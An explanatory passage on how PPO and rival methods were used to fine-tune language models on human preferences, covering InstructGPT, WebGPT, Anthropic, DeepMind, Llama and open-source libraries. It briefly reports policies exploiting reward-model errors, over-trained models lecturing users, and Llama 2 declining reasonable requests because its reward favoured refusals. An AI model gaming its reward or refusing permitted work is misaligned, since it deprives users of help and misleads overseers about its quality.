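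PPO-ptx had drawbacks besides the longer training. Labelers liked its responses about as much as plain PPO's, but the smallest model became less truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, an automatic scorer rated 55 percent of the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's answers true. PPO-ptx scored 30 percent, slightly below GPT-3 at the same size. Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, pointed out to Ouyang and colleagues that this scorer overstated the gains of their PPO models, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. But the team's human evaluation also put the small PPO-ptx model slightly below GPT-3. At 175 billion parameters, the drop was only from 76 to 71 percent, and both models were far ahead of GPT-3's 28. The team also warned that training on unfiltered internet text could bring back undesirable behavior that such text contains.

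### The cost next to pretraining

Two years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues had listed the compute needed for PPO as a limitation. Ouyang and colleagues compared it with the compute used to pretrain GPT-3 and turned it into an argument for the method. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to one day of computation at $10^{15}$ operations per second.

| Training of a 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
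|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.6% |

PPO-ptx took about 12 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, but both took very little compared with pretraining. Labelers also preferred the small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 over 100 times larger, so Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing in alignment was then more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

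The figures for fine-tuning cover one run each. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that data collection and all the experimental runs also cost only a fraction of GPT-3's training, but did not itemize these costs. Much of the saving came from using a small reward model and critic. In preliminary experiments, these had produced PPO models as strong as those trained with larger ones. The cost argument is therefore weaker for a developer whose critic is as large as the policy.

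Needing little compute relative to pretraining is an argument for any preference fine-tuning method with similar requirements, not only for PPO. Ouyang and colleagues listed alternatives to PPO among their open questions, including expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly imitates the best answers that a search can find, and simpler methods that imitate only some of the ranked responses. They had tried neither. They explained their choice of PPO briefly, saying that they were following Stiennon and colleagues "once again".

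### WebGPT, where best-of-n won

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) introduces PPO in the same words, but it also tests an alternative. Five of its researchers also worked on InstructGPT, including John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper.

WebGPT is a GPT-3 model that answers questions using a text-only web browser. At each step it issues a command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage, and it finally writes an answer that cites its quotations. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Nakano and colleagues trained a supervised model on about 6,000 contractor demonstrations of browser use and a reward model on 21,500 contractor comparisons between answers. They then optimized against the reward model with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n.

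In comparisons of 175-billion-parameter models, people preferred the best of 64 answers from the supervised model to a single answer from it 68 percent of the time. They preferred the PPO model's answers to the supervised model's only 58 percent of the time. Choosing among several answers from the PPO model was little better than choosing among several from the supervised model. The team therefore left reinforcement learning out of its main evaluation "for simplicity". People preferred the answers of its best model, which used best-of-64 and no PPO, to the human demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time and to Reddit's highest-voted answers 69 percent of the time.

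PPO also moved further from the supervised model than best-of-64 did, for a smaller gain. The team stopped the 175-billion-parameter run at a KL divergence of about 12, while picking the best of 64 answers amounts to a divergence of about 3.2 by the formula given earlier. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern with summaries.

Nakano and colleagues offered several possible explanations, some specific to browsing. Search results are unpredictable, and a model that makes 64 attempts can visit many more websites and evaluate what it found afterwards. Other explanations apply to PPO in general. Unlike best-of-n, PPO needs tuning. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from supervised and best-of-n models, so it may have scored those more accurately than PPO's unfamiliar answers. PPO also makes a model's answers less varied, so best-of-n has less to choose from when the two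 methods are combined.

WebGPT searched the web once and then had the model write 16 answers from the same references, which roughly doubled what the model learned from each sample. It used very large batches to get enough clipping, with each round lasting several hours, but the clip still affected only 1 to 2 percent of tokens. Like InstructGPT, it went over each batch once, because saving compute mattered more than saving samples. Much of PPO's initial lead over the supervised model disappeared after tuning the supervised model's training length and sampling temperature, which shows that a weak baseline can make PPO look better than it is.

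The result is evidence against PPO as the best optimizer for every task, but best-of-64 was not an easy replacement for OpenAI. It requires generating 64 answers to every question, each of which could take WebGPT up to 100 browsing actions, while PPO needs its extra compute only during training. Nakano and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning gave some benefit when less compute was available for each question. This is a plausible reason for a company serving many customers to keep PPO, though neither team gave it as the reason for its choice. Neither paper reports fine-tuning on the winning answers instead, a method Meta later combined with PPO for Llama 2.

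### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had built the chatbot from a GPT-3.5 series model that finished pretraining early that year. The training method was the same as InstructGPT's, but OpenAI added new dialogues written by its trainers to the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue form. To collect rankings, it randomly selected messages the chatbot had written in conversations with trainers, sampled several alternatives for each, and had trainers rank them.

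OpenAI wrote in the announcement that with the reward models "we can fine-tune the model using Proximal Policy Optimization", and that it had performed several iterations of the process. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had said that ranking and PPO could alternate indefinitely, but most of their rankings compared responses from supervised models. Repeating the cycle addresses one of the weaknesses that Nakano and colleagues suspected, provided the later rankings include responses from models already trained with PPO, because the reward model then learns to judge the kind of text that PPO produces.

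ChatGPT brought the recipe, with PPO named as its final stage, to a much larger audience. Hugging Face, which maintains widely used open-source AI libraries, described how developers saw the method in its explainer *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*. It said that for a long time people would have thought it impossible to train a language model with reinforcement learning, and that PPO was what "multiple organizations seem to have gotten to work." These successes gave newcomers a good reason to start with PPO because they suggested it was feasible, but they did not establish whether it worked better than the alternatives.

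## Anthropic's assistants and DeepMind's different choice, 2022

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, presented an assistant trained on human preferences in April 2022, a month after InstructGPT. Like OpenAI, it used PPO. DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, presented two such systems that year, GopherCite in March and Sparrow in September, but trained both with advantage actor-critic (A2C). A2C is older than PPO, and Christiano and colleagues had used it for Atari games in 2017.

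### PPO at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. They fine-tuned each model to behave as if a prompt with sample conversations from a good assistant always came first, instead of using contractors' demonstrations as Ouyang and colleagues had. Crowdworkers then chatted with the models, mostly the largest, and picked the better of two responses at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response.

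Anthropic used a clip ratio of 0.2 and no discount, as OpenAI did, but a far weaker KL penalty. Its coefficient was 0.001, compared with 0.05 for OpenAI's summaries and about 0.02 for InstructGPT. The divergence from the starting model typically stayed below 100, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1. A gap of 0.1 between two scores means only a 52.5 percent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary".

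Anthropic's team made one pass over each batch when comparing model sizes, two when testing the reward model and four for their final assistant. They found that more passes typically made training more stable. They give no figures for this, but few other papers report whether PPO's repeated passes help with language models. Training was still fragile. Small models were harder to stabilize than large ones, some runs had to end early, and the team dropped a 3-billion-parameter coding model from one experiment because they could not stabilize its training.

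The benchmark losses that Ouyang and colleagues had found appeared only in Anthropic's smaller models. After PPO training without any pretraining text mixed in, the two largest scored higher on every standard test except a set of trivia questions. The projects differed in too many ways to say why, but PPO evidently doesn't have to damage a large model's other abilities. In a rough comparison with best-of-n, Bai and colleagues' final assistant seemed to do about as well as the best of 64 responses from the starting model, or better. This result is more favorable to PPO than WebGPT's, though the models compared came from different stages of the project, with different data and settings.

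### How PPO got there

Bai and colleagues said only that they used PPO to "stabilize RL training", and they did not test this claim by comparing PPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm. They presented their method as following Stiennon and colleagues, from whom they took both the KL penalty and the use of the raw reward model score. They acknowledged that there was "no good reason" for using the raw score beyond precedent and simplicity.

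Some of the same people were also involved. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, and Amodei also co-wrote the 2020 summarization paper. At Anthropic, Amodei led the work to build and test the reinforcement learning infrastructure, and Brown led the engineering, including the design and stability of the reinforcement learning systems. Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse wrote the PPO implementation. The team thanked Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Jan Leike and Jeff Wu, who had all worked on OpenAI's preference papers, for comments on the draft.

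Anthropic's choice of PPO adds less support for the method than a second laboratory's choice normally would, because it was built there by people who had already made PPO work at another company.

### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues found that for much of each training run, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. If the reward had risen by one point at a divergence of 4, for example, it would have risen by two points at a divergence of 16.

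Their explanation considers a small change $\delta$ in the policy. KL divergence is zero when the policy hasn't changed and positive for a change in any direction, so for small changes it is proportional to $\delta^2$. The gain in reward is proportional to $\delta$, because nobody had optimized the starting model for reward, so some direction of change improves it immediately. The gain in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence.

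The formula for the ideal policy that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 leads to the same shape. Suppose the rewards of the starting model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ then raises the average reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and produces a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

$$\text{gain in reward} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$$

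Under this assumption, no optimizer can get more reward for the same divergence. Bai and colleagues guessed that their line might be this upper bound. They also noticed a similar curve in OpenAI's 2020 results for best-of-n, and suggested that PPO might change the model in much the same way as picking its best responses. The square-root pattern is therefore poor evidence for PPO in particular, since any competent optimizer should produce it. The pattern is still useful for planning. Because the lines for different model sizes were roughly parallel, a developer could train a small model and use it to estimate how much reward a larger one would get.

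### How long the reward model holds up

A higher reward is useful only while the reward model's scores still match human preferences. To test whether they did without paying for new labels, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used PPO to optimize the policy against the first model and scored the same responses with the second, which had no influence on training.

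The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors peculiar to the first. Larger reward models were more robust. As Bai and colleagues pointed out, the test can detect only errors that the two models do not share, so the exploitation may start earlier. When crowdworkers compared versions of the assistant from different points in training, the improvement was smaller than the reward model had predicted. Much of that gap arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the prompts used for scoring.

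The team blamed the reward model's weakness at high scores on a shortage of good responses in its training data. To fix this, the team gave crowdworkers access to the newest assistants, collected comparisons of the assistants' responses, and retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch on all the data. It repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons, all on helpfulness. Because reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied, the team deployed several versions at once.

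To check that the gain came from the kind of data and not just the amount, Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter assistants on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set of comparisons came entirely from the project's starting model. The other drew equally on the starting model, best-of-n responses and the weekly assistants. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. Both assistants were trained with the same PPO settings, so the improvement came from the data used to train the reward model.

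### AI labels, same reinforcement learning

In December 2022, Anthropic changed the reward again. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) removed human labels from the harmlessness half of the training. They wrote 16 short principles, such as choosing the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. In the supervised stage, a model criticizes and rewrites its own harmful answers, and Anthropic fine-tunes a model on the rewrites. A reinforcement learning stage then starts from the fine-tuned model.

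For the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to a harmful prompt. Another language model reads both, along with one of the principles picked at random, and answers a multiple-choice question about which response is better. Its probabilities for the two options become the label. If it gives the first response a probability $p$, the reward model's loss for the pair is

$$-\,p\,\log \sigma\big(r_1 - r_2\big) - (1-p)\,\log \sigma\big(r_2 - r_1\big)$$

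When $p$ is 1, this is the loss Ouyang and colleagues used for human choices. A $p$ of 0.7 trains the reward model to prefer the first response only moderately. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the labeling model reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the team got better results by limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

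Anthropic trained the reward model on 182,831 such AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues wrote that the rest of the pipeline was identical to RLHF and that all runs used the hyperparameters of the April paper. Their account of this stage does not name PPO, but because the procedure and settings were the same, Anthropic presumably kept PPO while replacing a large part of the human feedback with AI feedback.

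Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because Anthropic now told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones, while the older human labels had tended to reward evasion. With too much training, the new models could lecture users harshly or reassure them that "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Models trained on human labels earlier in 2022 had similarly recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. The similar failures under both kinds of label suggest that the cause was optimizing hard against an imperfect reward model.

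Outside Anthropic, the two papers helped make PPO look like a fixed part of the method. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), a project from Meta and two Californian universities, describes a standard RLHF procedure as one that uses an algorithm "such as PPO" and refers readers to the April paper for details. Because Anthropic had not released the code or models for *Constitutional AI*, Yang and colleagues rebuilt its reinforcement learning stage with PPO from an academic codebase. They noted that any other reinforcement learning algorithm could take PPO's place.

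The 2022 papers document the optimizer Anthropic used for its research models that year, but they are not evidence of which optimizer it used for Claude, the commercial assistant it has sold since 2023.

### A2C at DeepMind

A2C and PPO are close relatives, and both take their advantages from a critic. A2C then makes a single update in the direction

$$\hat A_t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

and discards the batch, where $a_t$ is the token written at position $t$ and $s_t$ is the text before it. The thesis *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) explains the weakness that PPO was meant to fix. If one update is too large, the policy can fall into bad behavior, and since it learns from its own output, that behavior then reinforces itself. Programmers usually turn A2C into PPO by swapping A2C's policy loss for the clipped objective.

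The clip has no effect on the first update of a round, so PPO's first update is the same as A2C's, and the algorithms differ only in later updates. Anthropic's comparison of model sizes and InstructGPT each made a single pass over each batch, so their training was fairly close to A2C. DeepMind dropped the clip and the repeated use of each batch but kept the critic.

GopherCite was a 280-billion-parameter model that answered questions with a verbatim quotation from a web page as evidence. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned it on answers that raters had approved, trained a reward model on about 33,000 comparisons and then ran A2C. They do not explain the choice of A2C when describing their method. They took the training setup from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), a DeepMind paper from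 the month before, in which one model learned to write questions that draw harmful answers from another.

In that setup, the critic needed little extra memory because it shared one network with the policy. A small component on top made the critic's predictions, and the first 64 of the network's 80 layers stayed frozen during training. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, extended this sharing to all five models needed to train Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter chatbot that could search the web. The models shared a base of 64 frozen layers and each had its own top 16, so they took up 144 layers in memory instead of the 400 that five complete models would need. None of this depends on A2C, and a PPO user could do the same. However, Stiennon and colleagues had measured lower reward when the policy and critic shared a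 network, so saving memory this way may have reduced performance.

DeepMind also applied the KL penalty differently. OpenAI and Anthropic had subtracted an estimate of it, based on the sampled tokens, from the reward. For GopherCite, DeepMind added the penalty to the training loss and computed it over the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

GopherCite's raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the accompanying quotation supported it. The table shows the share of answers that met both criteria, for 115 short factual questions and 121 questions that called for an explanation.

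| Answers from | Factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, one answer | 50% | 36% |
| A2C model, one answer | 61% | 46% |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80% | 58% |
| A2C model, best of several | 75% (of 64) | 67% (of 16) |

Each figure has a margin of error of six to eight points. A2C improved single answers by about ten points on both sets, and choosing the best of 64 answers from the supervised model gave a larger gain. Menick and colleagues noted that the ranking had been the same in WebGPT, which used PPO. Best-of-n's advantage in these two projects therefore probably depended little on the reinforcement learning algorithm. For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues combined A2C with best-of-8, and this version did best both in raters' preferences and at following its rules when people tried to make it break them.

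Glaese and colleagues report that V-MPO, a more elaborate algorithm, did not perform significantly better than A2C and took more computation. They describe their A2C as equivalent to REINFORCE with a baseline, a much older method that uses the reward actually received minus a prediction of that reward, with no bootstrapping. They mention no trial of PPO, so their results cannot rank it against A2C. But GopherCite and Sparrow do show that a very large language model can learn from preferences without PPO's clip.

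DeepMind and OpenAI most likely each chose methods from their own research. A2C and V-MPO came out of DeepMind, and PPO came out of OpenAI. DeepMind was familiar with PPO, since Geoffrey Irving co-wrote both DeepMind papers and OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2. Other developers did without reinforcement learning altogether. Google's LaMDA chatbot, also published in 2022, relied on supervised fine-tuning and on ranking several candidate responses. PPO was thus the default at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had many ties to each other, while Google continued to use simpler methods when it later trained its open Gemma models with REINFORCE.

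## Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4, 2023 to 2025

Meta has published more about how it trained its downloadable Llama models than OpenAI has about ChatGPT. It used PPO for the Llama 2 chat models in 2023 but left PPO out of the training recipe it published for Llama 3 in July 2024. Meta returned to online reinforcement learning for Llama 4 in April 2025 but did not name the algorithm.

### Llama 2: rejection sampling, then PPO

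*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes chat models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Meta released all but the 34-billion model, which it had not had time to test enough for safety. The team started with 27,540 written demonstrations. When they checked 180 examples by hand, the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so they put more of the annotation effort into comparing model responses. They eventually collected 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, using responses from the latest models so that the reward models stayed accurate as the policy changed.

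Each new batch of comparisons let the team train better reward models and then a better chat model, and they numbered the chat models RLHF-V1 to V5. They called PPO "the standard in RLHF literature", but until V4 they used only rejection sampling. They sampled answers only from the 70-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned the smaller models on its best answers too. After V4, they ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling had produced.

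Touvron and colleagues distinguish the two methods by breadth and depth. Rejection sampling generates many answers to each prompt, all from the same version of the model. PPO generates one answer per prompt, and each new batch comes from a model already updated on the previous batch. PPO drew new samples 200 to 400 times in a single run, whereas rejection sampling drew them once per version. The team thought their repeated rounds had made the two methods less different.

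With rejection sampling, V3 learned only from answers that V2 had written, and it got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. From then on the team also trained on the best answers from all earlier versions. They say this fixed the problem but give no figures.

"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" doesn't explain why Meta used rejection sampling before PPO. One likely reason is that rejection sampling needs no critic and can start as soon as there is a reward model.

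### Two reward models, one reward

Helpfulness and safety can conflict, so Meta trained a separate reward model for each. To combine their scores, Touvron and colleagues used a rule instead of an average:

$$R_c(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} R_s(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag, or } R_s(y \mid x) < 0.15 \\ R_h(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Meta had tagged the prompts most likely to lead to unsafe answers. If an answer to an untagged prompt scores 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.60 for safety, the reward is 0.80. If its safety score is instead 0.10, which is below the 0.15 threshold, the reward is 0.10. On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 percent of the unsafe responses.

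The program then converted the combined score $R_c$ to log odds, $\log\frac{R_c}{1-R_c}$, which turns 0.80 into about 1.4 and 0.10 into about −2.2. It standardized these log odds ("whitening") to keep training stable and the reward balanced against the KL penalty.

For tagged prompts, the reward depended only on safety, so an unhelpful refusal could score highly. This may be one reason the finished models sometimes declined reasonable requests, a flaw that Touvron and colleagues acknowledge.

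The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators on comparisons of its own kind, grouped by how strongly the annotators preferred one response over the other.

| Annotators' preference | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
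| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Guessing would score 50 percent, so rejection sampling and PPO both relied on a reward that was good at identifying clearly worse answers but not much better than chance on close calls.

### Settings, and generation that ran 20 times slower

The PPO settings closely resembled InstructGPT's. Touvron and colleagues used a clip ratio of 0.2 and batches of 512 responses. They split each batch into eight parts and made one update on each, so each batch again got a single pass. The KL coefficient was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. InstructGPT's was 0.02, but the values are not directly comparable because Llama 2's rewards were standardized. A run lasted 200 to 400 rounds and used roughly 100,000 to 200,000 responses, with early stopping based on results on held-out prompts.

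Generation was the main engineering problem. Meta trained with fully sharded data parallel (FSDP), which splits a model's weights among many GPUs and gathers them when a computation needs them. This works well for an update, which takes a fixed number of passes through the network, but token-by-token generation ran about 20 times slower, even with large batches and a cache of earlier computations. To address this, the team assembled the full weights on each machine once before generation and deleted them afterward, before training resumed.

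With this fix, a round on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds on average, so a complete run lasted between 18 and 37 hours. That is manageable for a company of Meta's size, though the paper doesn't give the number of GPUs.

### What PPO added

Touvron and colleagues do not quantify PPO's contribution. They chart the win rate of successive versions against ChatGPT, judged by their own reward models and then by GPT-4. According to the reward models, Llama 2 passed ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3, when the team had so far used only rejection sampling. The margins were smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, but the latest version still won more than 60 percent of the time.

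So PPO was not needed to overtake ChatGPT on this test. It may still have improved the later versions, but the rise after V3 doesn't isolate its effect, because the team was also collecting comparisons, retraining the reward models and reusing answers from earlier versions. Scoring by the reward models also favors whichever method optimizes hardest against them. As a check, the team applied a more general reward model trained on public datasets and saw no sign of the scores diverging.

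Human raters compared the finished 70-billion-parameter model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. Meta's model won 36 percent of the comparisons, tied 31.5 percent and lost about 32.5 percent. None of the prompts involved coding or reasoning, the abilities that mattered most in Meta's next two decisions.

### Llama 3: two accounts in three months

Meta (2024) announced the first Llama 3 models in April, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It described their post-training as a combination of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. According to *Llama 3*, a commentary on the release in the newsletter Interconnects, DPO was the only addition to Llama 2's methods, and most of the improvement came from cleaner data. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* reported that the training used more than 10 million human-annotated samples, but that the exact mix was unknown.

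Meta credited PPO and DPO together with large gains in reasoning and coding. According to Meta, a model sometimes produces correct reasoning on a question it usually fails but can't reliably choose it over its wrong attempts, and training on preferences teaches it to choose. This explanation fits PPO and DPO equally well, and the announcement does not separate their effects.

In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, including a model with 405 billion parameters, and published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta used supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO, and wrote that it preferred this relatively simple procedure to reinforcement learning algorithms that "tend to be less stable and harder to scale". It also tried PPO, and reported that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval, which uses a program to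 check whether responses follow instructions about things like length or format.

The paper does not back these claims with figures for the compute each method used or the score of a model trained with PPO. It does list IFEval scores for the finished models, including 88.6 for the 405-billion-parameter model, compared with 85.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores show that Meta's final training process worked, but not that PPO would have done worse.

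The April and July accounts could both be true. All the results in the July paper are for Llama 3.1, and its description of post-training applies to the 405-billion-parameter model unless otherwise noted. Meta may have used PPO for the April models and dropped it for the larger one, or changed its mind after comparing the methods, but it doesn't say which in the paper.

### What Meta kept from RLHF without PPO

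Meta kept the reward model after the change because rejection sampling used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, a set of course materials, describes this as a complex recipe with simpler optimizers, in which the reward model is only a filter.

Generating that many answers was still a lot of work, but unlike in PPO, it could run separately from training, with the model fixed. Meta therefore no longer had to switch between training and generation in every round, as it had with Llama 2. It also more than doubled the speed of rejection sampling by using software designed for serving models, which included a more efficient way of storing the cache.

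DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and its main risk is that the pairs may come from a different model than the one being trained. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* addresses this with six rounds of training. In each round, Meta collected new comparisons between answers from its recent models. It ran DPO mostly on the newest batches but trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Using recent batches kept DPO's data closer to the current policy, although Meta refreshed the data only six times.

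DPO also needed changes to train stably. Both responses in a pair contain the same formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a turn, so the loss pushed the probability of these tokens up and down at once. Meta suspected that this made models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly, so it excluded those tokens from the loss. It also added an imitation term on the preferred responses, with a weight of 0.2, to keep their probability from falling. When Meta claimed that PPO was less stable, it was therefore comparing PPO with this stabilized version of DPO.

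### Llama 4: online training returns

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (April 2025) described a different order: light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta released Scout and Maverick and previewed Behemoth, which was still in training. All three models use a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only part of the network. Maverick uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and Behemoth uses 288 billion of nearly two trillion.

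Meta reported that supervised fine-tuning and DPO could constrain a model too much, limiting its exploration during reinforcement learning and lowering its accuracy in reasoning, coding and math. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the answers a model produces, so if earlier training has taught the model to answer every problem in much the same way, it may never produce the unusual solution that would have earned a reward.

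The company therefore used Llama models to identify easy examples and removed more than half of Maverick's supervised data. For Behemoth, it removed 95 percent. It also chose harder prompts for reinforcement learning. One of its tools was pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A problem the model solves 5 percent of the time has a pass@8 of about 34 percent, so eight attempts will often include a success to learn from. With Maverick, Meta alternated between training the model and using it to filter out prompts that had become too easy. With Behemoth, it gradually made the prompts harder and dropped those with "zero advantage".

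The announcement doesn't name the optimizer or the source of the reward. The phrase "zero advantage" suggests a method that uses advantages, such as PPO, A2C or GRPO. Under GRPO, a prompt has zero advantage, and teaches the model nothing, when all its responses get the same reward, whereas with a critic its advantages would seldom be exactly zero. The reference to pass@k suggests rewards based on success or failure, as with a math answer or a coding test. Both clues fit GRPO and verifiable rewards slightly better than the PPO of Llama 2, but they are too weak to settle the question. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of public information, lists the same three post-training stages.

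Meta said its reinforcement learning produced a "step change in performance" for Maverick, but it gave no test scores from before and after. It also didn't compare the new order with Llama 3's recipe on the same model.

### Staff, scale and software

Thomas Scialom led post-training for both Llama 2 and Llama 3, according to Latent Space's *Llama 2, 3 & 4*, the notes to a podcast interview with him. He had therefore overseen PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model before he and his colleagues chose DPO for Llama 3 in 2024, so inexperience with PPO doesn't explain the switch. His experience lends their judgment some weight, even without published numbers.

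Model size is a better explanation. Pretraining the 405-billion-parameter model took almost 50 times as much compute as pretraining the largest Llama 2, and the model has nearly six times as many parameters. If the time for a PPO round grew in proportion to parameters on the same hardware, Llama 2's 330 seconds would become about 32 minutes, and a run of 200 to 400 rounds would take four to nine days. Meta had more GPUs by then, so real runs could have been much faster, but slow runs would still have been hard to fit into a schedule with six rounds of post-training and many experiments. The size of the critic matters too. OpenAI used a small critic even with a 175-billion-parameter policy, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not give the size of the critic Meta used when it tried PPO.

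By 2025, Meta had also rebuilt its reinforcement learning software. Meta wrote that its existing framework kept all the models in memory together, at the expense of compute memory. The new one put different models on separate GPUs, balanced the load according to their speed and let them run without waiting for one another. Meta reported that training was about ten times as efficient as in previous generations, but did not describe the test. If most of that gain came from the software, some of the difficulty of scaling that Meta had attributed to reinforcement learning in 2024 came from its own tools and not from the algorithm.

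Llama 2's training signal came almost entirely from human comparisons, through the two reward models. Llama 3 also used automatic checks for code. Meta's team found that training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own generated data did not help and could make it worse, so they ran the programs it wrote against unit tests and had it correct the failures. This produced about a million coding dialogues, which they used for supervised fine-tuning. The same checks could also have provided a reward for reinforcement learning, but the July recipe did not use them that way.

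None of the three reports includes a full-scale comparison of PPO with its alternative using the same starting model and the same data. Meta could have run that test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at a small fraction of the cost. The result might not have carried over to the 405-billion-parameter model, though, since Bai and colleagues had found PPO harder to stabilize on small models than on large ones, while Meta's team said it was hard to scale up.

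## PPO in open-source training libraries, 2020 to 2026

Meta could write its own training software and replace it when it ran too slowly, but most other developers who wanted to train a model on preferences began with a free library and tended to first try whatever method it supported. For the first few years that method was PPO. The most popular of these libraries still includes PPO in 2026, but its maintainers no longer promise to keep the PPO code stable.

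### From OpenAI's code to a choice of libraries

OpenAI published the code for both of its early language projects, the 2019 experiments with GPT-2 and the 2020 work on summaries. Hugging Face's library TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning) dates from about the same time. *TRL v1.0* (2026), the maintainers' announcement, describes it as a former research codebase whose first commit is more than six years old. *PPO Trainer*, the manual for TRL's original PPO program, calls the program "heavily inspired" by OpenAI's summarization work.

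The library handled the parts of PPO that are easy to get wrong, such as the probability ratios, the KL penalty and the advantages. The user supplied a model, prompts and a way to score text, such as a hand-written rule, a standard metric or a reward model. The manual's example trains GPT-2 with a sentiment classifier as the reward, much as Ziegler and colleagues had done with Amazon reviews.

The default settings also came largely from OpenAI. The clip ratio was 0.2, $\lambda$ was 0.95, the discount was 1, and the program made four passes over each batch. It adjusted the KL penalty with a controller like the one from 2019, with a target divergence of 6, the value OpenAI had used for the descriptiveness task. The critic was a small extra output on the policy network, which saved memory, but Stiennon and colleagues had already dropped this design in 2020.

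Hugging Face promoted the library with tutorials. The list of posts on the library's main documentation page, *TRL*, begins with an explainer on RLHF from December 2022, published a few days after ChatGPT's release. In March 2023, Hugging Face published instructions for fine-tuning a 20-billion-parameter model with RLHF on a consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory, and in April it published a hands-on guide to fine-tuning Meta's first LLaMA model with RLHF.

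The research group CarperAI released trlX in 2022 to bring this kind of training to models too large for one GPU. Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat (2023) combined InstructGPT's three stages into a single pipeline that turned a pretrained model into a PPO-trained one. OpenRLHF (2023) and ByteDance's veRL (2024) were built for clusters. OpenRLHF combines DeepSpeed for training with vLLM, a fast text-generation program, which addresses the slow generation that had troubled Meta with Llama 2. By March 2026, veRL's users had tested it on a model with 671 billion parameters. Both libraries are harder to set up than TRL. Hugging Face, which develops TRL, rates the burden as "high" for OpenRLHF and "very high" for veRL.

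### Why results were hard to reproduce

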